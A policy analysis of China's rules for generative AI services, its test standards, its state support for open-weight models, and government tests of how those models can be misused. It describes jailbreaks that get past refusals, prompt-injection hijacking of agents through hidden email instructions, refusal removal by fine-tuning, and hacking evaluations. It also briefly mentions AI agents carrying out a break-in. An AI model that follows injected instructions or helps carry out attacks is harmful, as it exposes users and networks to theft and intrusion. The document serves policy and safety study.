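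Standards on risk assessment and testing could affect open-weight models if developers had to meet them before release. The roadmap also includes a guide to building safety guardrails to address loss of control, but Concordia AI found it unclear whether anyone was writing it. TC260 was further along with standards for labelling AI-generated content and had completed some of them by October 2025.

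The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was making similar plans. It set up its own committee for AI standards in December 2024, and in March 2025 the committee released a draft guide that included standards on risk classification and governance. The committee planned to finish these within two to three years as industry standards, which rank below national ones.

On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 came out, TC260 released a practice guide on responding to AI emergencies. It grades incidents that have already happened on a separate four-tier scale, based on the importance of the affected services or data, the business losses and the harm to society. Concordia AI reports that the guide classifies model tampering as a type of cyberattack and lists an AI system sharing hacking techniques as an example of a content incident.

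The guide tells service providers to monitor a model's inputs, outputs and parameters, to notify regulators of significant incidents, and to contain the damage by suspending the service or retraining the model. Like its counterpart in version 1.0, this advice does not cover copies of a model that people download and run themselves.

Ten days after the release of version 2.0, according to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 invited organisations to help draft the standard for grading risks. A formal standard could help companies and regulators apply the five levels consistently by setting definitions and thresholds for each factor. Neither Sheehan and Singer nor SESEC reports any later step, and the standard's current status is unclear.

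SESEC gives the standard's title as "Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application". The word "Application" could be important for open-weight models. If the standard covers only applications, a company that publishes a model's weights without running a service may not have to grade anything, and the duty would fall on the people who download the model and build something with it.

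## The rules for public AI services and what they ask of open models

TC260's frameworks are advice, but a company that runs a chatbot for the Chinese public also has binding duties. These come mainly from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August. They regulate services, so they probably don't cover someone who only publishes a model's weights or only runs a downloaded copy at home.

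### Whom the Interim Measures bind

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) applies the measures to the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The English text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines providers as organisations or individuals, so a one-person business can be a provider. Providers include those who offer a model through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

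Article 2 of the measures excludes companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The exclusion applies however capable the model is, so a laboratory that trains a dangerous model and experiments with it internally has no obligations under the measures.

Providers are responsible for what their services generate, much as a publisher is. If they discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, take it down, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities. Article 14 also requires providers to keep records and to act against users who break the law with the service, for example by warning them or cutting off their access. These rules do not extend to downloaded copies of a model.

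### Filing and registration

Under Article 17, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. A general-purpose chatbot would presumably qualify, since people can ask it about politics. As SESEC explains, providers base the assessment on TC260's safety requirements for generative AI and submit the report when they file.

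Firms that build on a filed model face an easier process. Local regulators register applications that directly call such a model, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), a commercial guide, tells foreign companies that such an app will probably need only registration.

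By the end of 2025, providers had completed 748 national filings and 435 registrations. Notices for January to April 2026, summarised by Digital Policy Alert, bring the totals to 868 filings and 530 registrations.

Many companies that publish weights also run a public chatbot on the same model, and the chatbot triggers the duty to file. A company that published the weights without ever offering a chatbot might have nothing to file.

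### Whether publishing weights is a service

The Interim Measures mention neither open source nor weights, so whether they cover publishing weights depends on the definitions in Article 22. "Generative AI technology" means models and related technologies that can generate content, and a provider is someone who uses this technology to provide generative AI services. On this reading, a company that uploads weights to Hugging Face is giving away the technology rather than providing a service, because the people who download the weights do the generating.

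The duties in the measures support this reading. A provider must sign agreements with registered users, protect what they type in and keep the service running reliably. Someone who publishes weights doesn't see what people type into their own copies and has no service to keep running. If the drafters had wanted to cover publishers, they would probably have included duties that a publisher could perform, such as testing before release.

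The narrower reading is more convincing, though the text doesn't rule out the broader one. The best argument for the broader reading is that Article 22 covers services provided through APIs "and other means", and a regulator could count a free download as another means because it gives the public the ability to generate content. However, the phrase describes ways to provide a service and doesn't make everything that helps people generate content a service. The narrower reading also fits the view of Özcan and colleagues that the measures apply to both open and closed models, because a public chatbot has to follow the rules whichever kind it uses.

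An older regulation, the deep synthesis provisions, may go further. In force since January 2023, it covers online services that use AI to generate text, voices or images. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, points out that "technical supporters", as well as service providers, must file their algorithms if the service can influence public opinion. A developer that helps a chatbot company install the developer's open-weight model might be a technical supporter, but the term is harder to apply to a developer that doesn't know the chatbot company exists.

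A future AI law could settle the question. The law firm Merits & Tree (2026) reports in its monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊*, that in July 2026 China's economic planning agency called for faster work on such a law.

### What a model has to pass

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets out how to test a generative AI service. China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It is only recommended, but it is written to support filing, which gives companies a practical reason to follow it. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it.

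CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives these main tests:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
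| Answers to questions that may produce risky content | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The 90% mark is in the main text of the standard. The other figures in the table come from an appendix of reference methods.

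An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern content such as subversion, terrorism, pornography and false information, and nine discrimination. The rest are commercial violations, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing all political questions.

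The list doesn't mention chemical weapons or malicious code. A question about making a nerve agent could fall under terrorism, national security or the catch-all category for illegal content. But a company could fill its question bank with requests for extremist propaganda and meet the required numbers without asking about weapons.

The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a company shouldn't count the effect of an outside filter towards the 90% mark. It has to train acceptable behaviour into the model, and people who download an unaltered copy of the weights get that training too.

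But none of the tests measures how well the training withstands fine-tuning, so a model that stops refusing after an hour of it could get the same score as one that still refuses after weeks.

The standard also requires providers to filter all their training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Filtering training data still affects a model's behavior after someone downloads it. However, the required filtering mainly targets content that Chinese law or official values condemn, so a respectable virology paper could pass. The 2024 framework's advice to exclude sensitive weapons data would do more to prevent weapons-related misuse.

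### Updates and models on phones

A provider must have a procedure for repeating its safety assessment after an important model update. It must also monitor the service and deal promptly with any problems it finds. These measures do not change copies of the weights that people already have.

The standard has separate requirements for models that run on a user's device. The provider must activate the service through official channels and include a security module that checks the model's output and keeps logs. The provider must also send fixes when the device is online and remind users to update if they haven't done so for a long time. Merits & Tree reports that seven generative AI services running on phones had completed filing by July 2026.

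These requirements show that regulators can extend some safeguards beyond a company's servers. But those safeguards depend on the software the company supplies around the model, and someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get that software.

### The requirement to build on filed models

The standard grew out of a TC260 technical document from February 2024, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The question banks and pass marks are almost the same in both, but the rule on other companies' models differs. Section 6(a) of the 2024 document required a provider that built its service on a third party's foundation model to use one that had been filed with the regulator.

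That clause would have discouraged Chinese companies from building public services on unfiled foreign models, including open-weight ones. It also gave Chinese developers a reason to file models they wanted other firms to use.

TC260 had removed the clause from the main requirements by May 2024, as the draft in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024) shows, and the final standard doesn't restore it. A provider now only "should" disclose which foundation model it uses, and the assessment treats this disclosure as optional. Article 7 of the Interim Measures still requires foundation models to have "lawful sources", but a model can have a lawful source without being filed.

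The condition still applies elsewhere. The easier registration route is for applications that call filed models, and some public subsidies also depend on filing. Under 北京经济技术开发区's *2026年上半年人工智能"模型券"办事指南*, the guide to a subsidy scheme in a Beijing development zone, organisations can recover up to half of what they spend on a model service only if the service has been filed with the CAC. The scheme covers private deployments, in which an organisation has its own installation of the model.

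Dropping the clause probably made little difference to deliberate misuse. Someone could have removed a filed model's refusals and still truthfully said that the base model was filed. The rules would have caught the problem only if the altered model failed its own safety assessment.

TC260 also dropped a warning that was more directly about misuse. In the 2024 document, it told providers to pay attention to the possible use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but set no test for this. The final standard does add regular checks for backdoors, which could help a company that builds on someone else's open weights.

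### One model, three users

Suppose a Chinese company runs a chatbot it has filed with regulators and publishes the model's weights. A hobbyist removes the model's refusals and runs the altered version at home. A start-up also removes the refusals, but offers its version to the public in China. Someone in another country offers an altered version to customers there.

The company owes the full set of provider duties to users of its own chatbot. For the downloaded copies, it probably owes nothing under the Interim Measures. The Cybersecurity Law, which China amended in October 2025 with effect from 1 January 2026, might add duties for those copies. Article 24, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), requires providers of network products and services to fix security defects they discover, tell users and notify the authorities.

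A company would have to act if its published model counts as a network product and easily removable refusals count as a security defect, though both conditions are debatable. Even if it had to act, it could only publish a better version and warn people about the old one.

**The hobbyist** isn't a provider, because nobody else uses the model. Removing the refusals breaks neither the Interim Measures nor the standard, although it may break the model's licence. What the hobbyist does next can still be illegal. Article 29 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids breaking into networks, supplying tools made specifically for such attacks or knowingly helping attackers. Article 48 forbids setting up websites or chat groups for fraud or for teaching criminal methods.

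If the conduct isn't serious enough to be a crime, the police can detain a person for up to 15 days under either article. The maximum fine is 1 million yuan under Article 29 and 500,000 yuan under Article 48. These rules also apply to someone who writes a phishing email without AI, and the police generally apply them only after learning of an offence.

The hobbyist might also upload the altered weights for others. A copy trained specifically to attack computer networks could count as a prohibited tool under Article 29. A copy that answers everything is harder to fit into that category, since it also has lawful uses. Article 50 requires software download sites to remove malicious programs they know about, but a model without refusals isn't obviously a malicious program.

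The start-up is a provider and has all of a provider's duties under the Interim Measures, even if it didn't train the original model. If its chatbot can influence public opinion, it needs a security assessment and a filing. It probably can't rely on the original company's filing, because it has altered the model that company assessed. An accurate assessment would also show that the altered model refuses fewer than 95% of the questions it should refuse.

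The start-up could restore the missing safeguards or abandon the service. If it launches without them, regulators can order it to suspend the service, and other laws may add fines or criminal penalties. The Cybersecurity Law also requires it, as a network operator, to keep network logs for at least six months and stop the spread of prohibited information. The Interim Measures place their duties on whoever provides the service, so they don't make the original company responsible for the start-up's users.

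The Interim Measures don't cover an operator abroad as long as it doesn't offer its service to the public in mainland China. If people in China can use the service, Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration of China ask other agencies to block it. Blocking protects users in China, but people elsewhere can still use the service.

The amended Cybersecurity Law reaches further abroad than before. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains that the old law dealt with foreign attacks on China's critical infrastructure, such as power and transport networks. Article 77 now covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, and the authorities may impose sanctions if the consequences are serious. An operator who helps customers attack a Chinese shop could therefore be liable in China. If all the victims are in Brazil, Brazilian law would normally apply, unless the operator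 or the computers used are in China.

The amendment changes little for someone who publishes weights. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and security supervision, but it doesn't specifically require testing a model before release. The amendment also raises the maximum fine for ordinary network operators from 100,000 to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) when neglect of their security duties has grave consequences, but a person running a model offline may not be operating a network.

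### Doubts about enforcement

CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) questions how enforceable the stricter parts of GB/T 45654-2025 are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release models. It also finds it unclear how far companies will follow China's generative AI standards, and notes that the authorities often publish the full texts months late. Companies waited two months to read the final version of this one. The 2024 document allowed providers to assess themselves, which saves the regulator work but lets companies choose easy questions.

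Regulators do act against services, however. Merits & Tree reports that in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against the abuse of AI, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. This is evidence that regulators actively enforce the rules, but also that many products break them. The figures don't show how many of those products used altered open-weight models.

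Supporters of this approach can reply that most people in China use AI through a service, so regulating services reaches nearly everyone. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports that the city's leading models had 1.439 billion registered users in January 2026, though the city accounted for only about 30% of the country's filed models. The user figure is larger than China's population, so it must count many people more than once or include users abroad. Even so, far more people probably use hosted chatbots than run models themselves.

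The reply is convincing if the aim is to control what the general public reads, because a few people running uncensored models at home make little difference. It is much weaker for cyberattacks or weapons, where a small group can do great harm with one altered copy.

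## The state's support for open-weight models

The rules for public AI services probably don't apply to a company that only publishes a model's weights, and other Chinese policies encourage companies to publish them. China's cabinet (the State Council) and its Foreign Ministry both issued documents promoting open-source AI in mid-2025, and Xi Jinping did the same in a speech in July 2026.

### The policy documents of 2025

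In The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes that Beijing favoured open source before ChatGPT arrived. Colville says that in the Five-Year Plan that began in 2021, the government encouraged institutions to publish their software code because it believed this would speed up scientific and technological progress. TC260's 2024 framework later recommended open-source AI as protection against foreign supply cut-offs.

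China's fullest domestic policy is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the "AI Plus" opinions. It instructs ministries and local governments to spread AI through the economy. Section 11 tells them to support open-source communities, bring models, tools and datasets together, and develop projects with international influence. It also proposes rewards for contributors, and says universities should count open-source work towards students' course credit and recognise it as a staff achievement.

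Section 11 gives no budget and no target for the number of open models, though the opinions promise more public funding for AI in general. Local governments are expected to work out the details. Chongqing's draft "AI Plus" plan for 2026–2030, for example, has a section on a city-wide open-source ecosystem.

The State Council attaches no safety condition to any of this support. It covers security in a separate section, where it calls for monitoring, risk warnings and graded management, and names problems such as bias and hallucinations (false model outputs that read as fact). The rewards could also encourage safety work. For example, a university could give a student the same credit for making a model's refusals harder to remove as for making the model faster, but the State Council doesn't suggest this.

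A month earlier, the World AI Conference in Shanghai had produced the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) for an international audience. Point 5 calls for cross-border open-source communities and "secure, reliable open-source platforms". This plan does include some safety measures, calling for a compliance system for open source and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. Such guidelines could cover testing before release or the removal of dangerous altered copies from hosting websites.

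Point 5 also limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. The plan doesn't define that term, so a government could use it to justify withholding the weights of a dangerous model. To address misuse, point 10 proposes systems for tracing the use of AI services, but these would not cover copies of a model that people run on their own machines.

### Xi's speech and the dispute over it

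Xi addressed the same conference in person on 17 July 2026. According to the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he urged countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing".

Much of the press took this as support for open-weight models. Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* reported that Xi had urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), ended its quotation at "open-source", which made the endorsement look narrower and firmer than it was.

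Colville thinks these readings go too far. Xi used a four-character slogan, 开源开放 ("open source and openness"), which first appeared alongside China's 2017 policy document on AI. Before ChatGPT's release, state media applied it to things such as cloud computing and datasets, and in March 2026 Xinhua used it for the design of AI chips. Everyday Chinese also doesn't distinguish "open-source" from "open-weight". Colville concludes that Xi endorsed sharing AI resources in general and made no promise about the weights of the most capable models.

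The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), published by Jiemian, encourages open-source ecosystems "in a responsible manner" and asks governments to respect companies' "independent choices". A company that prefers to keep its weights private could cite this passage in its defence.

Others saw a stronger commitment. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, took the speech to mean that China wasn't ready to give up open source despite the safety concerns. Companies seem to have interpreted it similarly. Two days after the speech, Alibaba said that its next model, Qwen-3.8, would be open, although it hadn't released the weights of Qwen-3.7. Colville thinks Xi's call was the likely reason.

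Colville is right about the wording, and the press was largely right about the immediate effect. The vague wording lets the government encourage open releases now and restrict the most capable models later without contradicting Xi. It was already considering restrictions. According to CNAS, Reuters reported nine days before the speech that the Commerce Ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing overseas access.

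Xi also called for stronger regulation in the same speech, with "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, noted the prominence of this call, since Chinese leaders had usually left safety to the end of their remarks. Schaefer expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Either could prevent misuse of downloaded models, though the tests would have to cover models with their refusals removed.

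At the same time, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was presumably criticizing American restrictions, but his position could also make it awkward for China to justify broad restrictions of its own.

### Why companies publish their weights

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to give models away, most obviously that people try free products. One good release can make a little-known laboratory known worldwide, and businesses that build on its model may later pay for hosting or support. Lindy AI, an American start-up, moved from Anthropic's closed models to DeepSeek in June 2026. Its founder told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), that the company was saving 90% on the cost of running AI.

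Open weights can also reassure customers who don't trust a Chinese supplier with their data. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service chatbot. After American lawmakers began investigating this in April 2026, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that no user data went to foreign entities. A company can give that assurance about a model it runs on computers it controls, but would find it much harder if every question went to a server in China. A customer would still have to check the model for backdoors.

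The evidence on recruitment is weaker. An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2026) cites a former employee of GitHub, a website for sharing code, who considers openness a source of talent and one reason China produces about half of the world's AI researchers. This claim is about a whole country's programming culture and doesn't show that publishing weights helps a particular company hire. Colville heard a more specific account from technicians at Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, when he visited China in May 2026. They told him that their research team favoured open source because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models.

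Competition also pushes companies towards open models. Baidu's chief executive argued for closed models until the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. Stanford researchers attribute such reversals to pressure from successful open models with permissive licences, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. When a good model is available for free, competitors can sell a closed model only if it is clearly better.

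Open models also compete with closed American ones on reliability of access. In June 2026 the United States briefly barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Z.ai released a large open model a day after Anthropic cut off international access to Fable 5. A foreign government can't switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded. This appeals to customers, but it also worries people trying to stop misuse.

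### What the state gains

The state's aims overlap with those of the companies but go further. One aim is to spread AI through the Chinese economy. The AI Plus opinions set an adoption target for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Hospitals and factories can adopt AI more cheaply by adapting a free model than by commissioning one. Kristy Loke, a researcher on China's AI governance, told Bloomberg that open source is central to both spreading AI and catching up with the United States, because Chinese developers build on one another's work.

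A second aim is influence abroad. Gu Lingyu, an AI researcher at Peking University, said at a roundtable published by a journal of China's Supreme People's Court that China's influence on international rule-making did not yet match its strength in open source. She thought "telling the story of China's open-source practices" could help it shape global rules. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 member countries by Reuters' count. Xi then promised developing countries 5,000 places on training and seminar programmes over five years.

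Schaefer also sees an opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. Lawfare similarly compares open weights with the subsidised equipment that helped Chinese telecom companies win a foothold abroad. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a telephone network needs spare parts and engineers from its supplier, whereas a downloaded model keeps working if its developer disappears. Dependence would have to come from newer versions, or from Chinese chips and cloud services sold alongside the model. Lindy's founder said a Chinese cut-off would hurt, but he expected American companies to match the Chinese open models within three to six months.

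The state also wants to withstand American controls on chips. News reports such as one in Egypt Independent link the open-source strategy to China's limited access to advanced chips and capital. A laboratory with few chips can start from another company's weights instead of paying to repeat the whole training run. The Stanford researchers found that Chinese developers also concentrate on models that need less computing power. Many use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parameters are active for each piece of text.

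Xiao argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that foreign controls obstruct the usual ways of acquiring technology but speed up the growth of a domestic ecosystem. Open models help only up to a point, because training and running them still requires chips.

All three aims depend on people being able to copy and adapt models freely, so requiring permission to publish any weights would hinder those aims. Restricting only the most dangerous models would hinder them much less. A clinic that wants to summarise patient notes, for example, probably doesn't need the most capable model in the country. Loke expects regulators to reserve the strictest restrictions for frontier companies.

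### How widely people use Chinese open models

Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of open models. Hugging Face reported in August 2026 that Qwen models had been downloaded about 2.045 billion times from its site that year, compared with about 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's (cited in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model*, CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, 2026).

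Sources disagree about what a larger figure for Qwen, 3 billion downloads, covers. Fortune (2026) and Global Times' *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026) present it as the number of downloads in six months, while CCPIT describes it as a cumulative total across all platforms, including the Chinese site ModelScope. CCPIT's description is more plausible because it explains why this figure differs from the smaller one.

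Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the preceding year, according to the company's spring 2026 report (Hugging Face, 2026). The Stanford researchers had put the Chinese share at 17.1% for the year to August 2025, just ahead of the American share of 15.8%. The two studies may have used different counting methods, so the rise could be smaller than it looks.

The number of altered models may matter more for misuse than the number of downloads. Alibaba says people have built more than 300,000 derivatives of the 460-odd models it has released. In September 2025, 63% of newly fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models. Most of these presumably serve harmless purposes, but even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals. Weak safeguards in a popular Chinese model may therefore affect many products whose makers never intended to remove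 them.

Researchers also use these models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined scientific papers that use language models. Among 2026 papers that used only one model family, 44% used an open-weight family, and Chinese families made up 60.5% of that open-weight use.

Developers use the OpenRouter marketplace to send requests to many companies' models. In the first week of July 2026, Chinese models handled 63% of the traffic from American firms there, up from less than 10% a year before, Bloomberg reported. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens the platform processed worldwide in the week to 22 November, their thirtieth week in the lead.

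OpenRouter's figures exaggerate the Chinese share of the whole market because they leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also measure hosted use, which the host can monitor. Download figures include the private copies that nobody can monitor, but they don't show what people do with those copies.

### Kimi K3 and the frontier

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke. Within a day, CNAS reports, it became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched ranking for frontend coding (building the parts of a website that users see), replacing Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced model.

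The ranking shows that a model anyone could download had caught up with the best closed models in at least one valuable kind of programming, though it doesn't prove that K3 equalled them in general. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told Bloomberg that Chinese models might match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos within months. Mythos can find and exploit well-hidden software flaws, at times without human supervision. Once an openly released model can do the same, its developer can't control who uses that ability.

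K3's size limits who can run it. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. A criminal would need a cluster of specialised chips or a cloud provider willing to rent them. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking* reports 968,000 downloads of K3 from Hugging Face by early August, but probably only a small fraction of those downloads led to anyone running the full model.

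K3 is also part of a trend of Chinese laboratories releasing very large open models. According to Global Times, the largest Chinese open release in each of the seven months of 2026 covered had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. The largest American release had fewer than 130 billion in five of those months. Parameter counts are a rough guide to ability, but they suggest that most decisions about publishing very capable models were now being made in China.

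### The safety case for openness

Chinese developers argue that open models can make people safer. When Z.ai (Zhipu) launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said that open release would make defensive security tools a public resource that developers worldwide could improve together. Its founder, Tang Jie, wrote in an internal memo that frontier AI should remain broadly accessible and called safety "the fundamental prerequisite" for such a powerful technology.

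The best practical example is Hugging Face's use of the earlier GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. An investigator may need a model to explain working attack code, and a restricted model's filter can easily mistake that question for a request from an attacker. A company that runs the model itself can also keep evidence about its weaknesses on its own computers.

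The episode shows that strict safeguards can hinder defenders, and that keeping weights private doesn't prevent every attack, since the agents came from a closed developer. But a model that explains attack code to an investigator will also explain it to a criminal. Whether open release helps defenders more than attackers depends on who can act faster. A large company may find and repair a flaw within hours, while a small hospital with the same free model may have nobody to install the repair. Closed developers could also give vetted investigators a less restricted version, which would provide much of the benefit without releasing it to everyone.

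Supporters of open release also point out that outsiders can inspect the model. Independent researchers can remove its refusals, measure what it knows and publish the results without the developer's permission. This is an advantage over a closed model, which outsiders can test only through the developer's service. But researchers can't identify dangerous knowledge just by reading the weights, and most developers don't publish the training data.

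Outside researchers also usually get the weights only when the public does. If they then find that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, they can warn people and the developer can improve its next release, but copies already downloaded remain in circulation. Independent testing would protect against misuse much better if selected researchers received the weights first and the developer waited for their results before releasing the model.

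## Tests and recorded misuse of Chinese open-weight models

Most of the public evidence on the misuse of Chinese open-weight models concerns hacking. Government institutes have tested whether the models will help with it, and security companies have traced real attacks to people who used them. This evidence covers four different things:

- An unaltered model carries out a harmful request without any special effort by the user.
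- A user gets past a model's refusals by wording the request in a particular way, which is known as jailbreaking.
- Someone removes the refusals from the weights, usually by fine-tuning.
- Someone uses a model in a real attack, whether or not they have altered it.

Of these, only removing refusals from the weights requires access to the weights. People can also jailbreak closed models or use them in attacks, so an incident involving a Chinese open-weight model doesn't necessarily show that openness caused the harm.

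### Harmful requests to unaltered models

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2026, is a good test of unaltered models. The institute gave 70 short hacking tasks to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with five attempts at each task. A data analyst who knows little about security could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually need someone with ten or more years of experience.

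Safeguards barely hindered the testers. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), but it complied when the testers tried the same task a few more times. Such refusals offer little protection, even against someone who doesn't know how to fine-tune a model.

The developers may have allowed some of this help on purpose. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their networks to find weak points, and a tester's request can look exactly like a criminal's. The results therefore show that the models will help with offensive hacking, but not that they would comply with every openly criminal request.

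How much this matters depends on how good the models are at hacking. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. UK AISI also ran both models ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5.

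UK AISI estimates that the Chinese models are four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. It treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare before open models catch up. The Chinese models were also cheaper: one run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker using V4-Pro could therefore afford many failed attempts.

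Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is more capable than either. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. The two institutes published it on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that use a software flaw) or carry out attacks.

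The exploit test used 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models tested reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In the simulated attack "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. But the simulation had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

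These figures compare the models' abilities, so they can't show whether K3 refuses less often than American models. The institutes switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on.

### Safeguards bypassed by prompting

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

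The difference is too large to be explained by the test alone, but it may exaggerate how much worse DeepSeek's training was. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's services, so any filters on DeepSeek's website did not affect the results. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4, so CAISI presumably had to use their services, where filters may have blocked some requests.

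However, CAISI was right to test the model without DeepSeek's filters when considering people who download it, because they don't get those filters either. The American group also included an open-weight model, gpt-oss, so the comparison was not only between open and closed models. A developer can release weights whose refusals are harder to bypass with prompts, even if someone could later remove those refusals.

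The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, though protection was improving and varied between companies.

CAISI also measured agent hijacking, which differs from jailbreaking in that the user is the victim. For example, an employee might ask an AI agent to summarise her emails, one of which contains hidden instructions to send her password to a stranger. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

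### Safeguards removed from the weights

None of these tests involved altering a model's weights. UK AISI writes that refusal training is "often easily reversible with access to the weights", but this is a general statement about open models, not a result from its work on GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro.

The finding very probably still applies to Chinese models, since the developer's nationality doesn't affect how fine-tuning removes refusals. But a regulator can't determine from a general finding how long a particular model's safeguards would last, or whether one Chinese developer's safeguards last longer than another's.

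A direct test would give a model the same requests before and after fine-tuning, and check whether it refuses and whether its answers are useful. For hacking, the results might barely differ, since the unaltered models already help. The test would reveal more on a subject such as nerve agents, where an unaltered model may withhold information it could provide. UK AISI warns that its hacking results can't be extended to other subjects, so they don't show how well these models refuse questions about weapons.

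### Kimi K3 and the open sandbox

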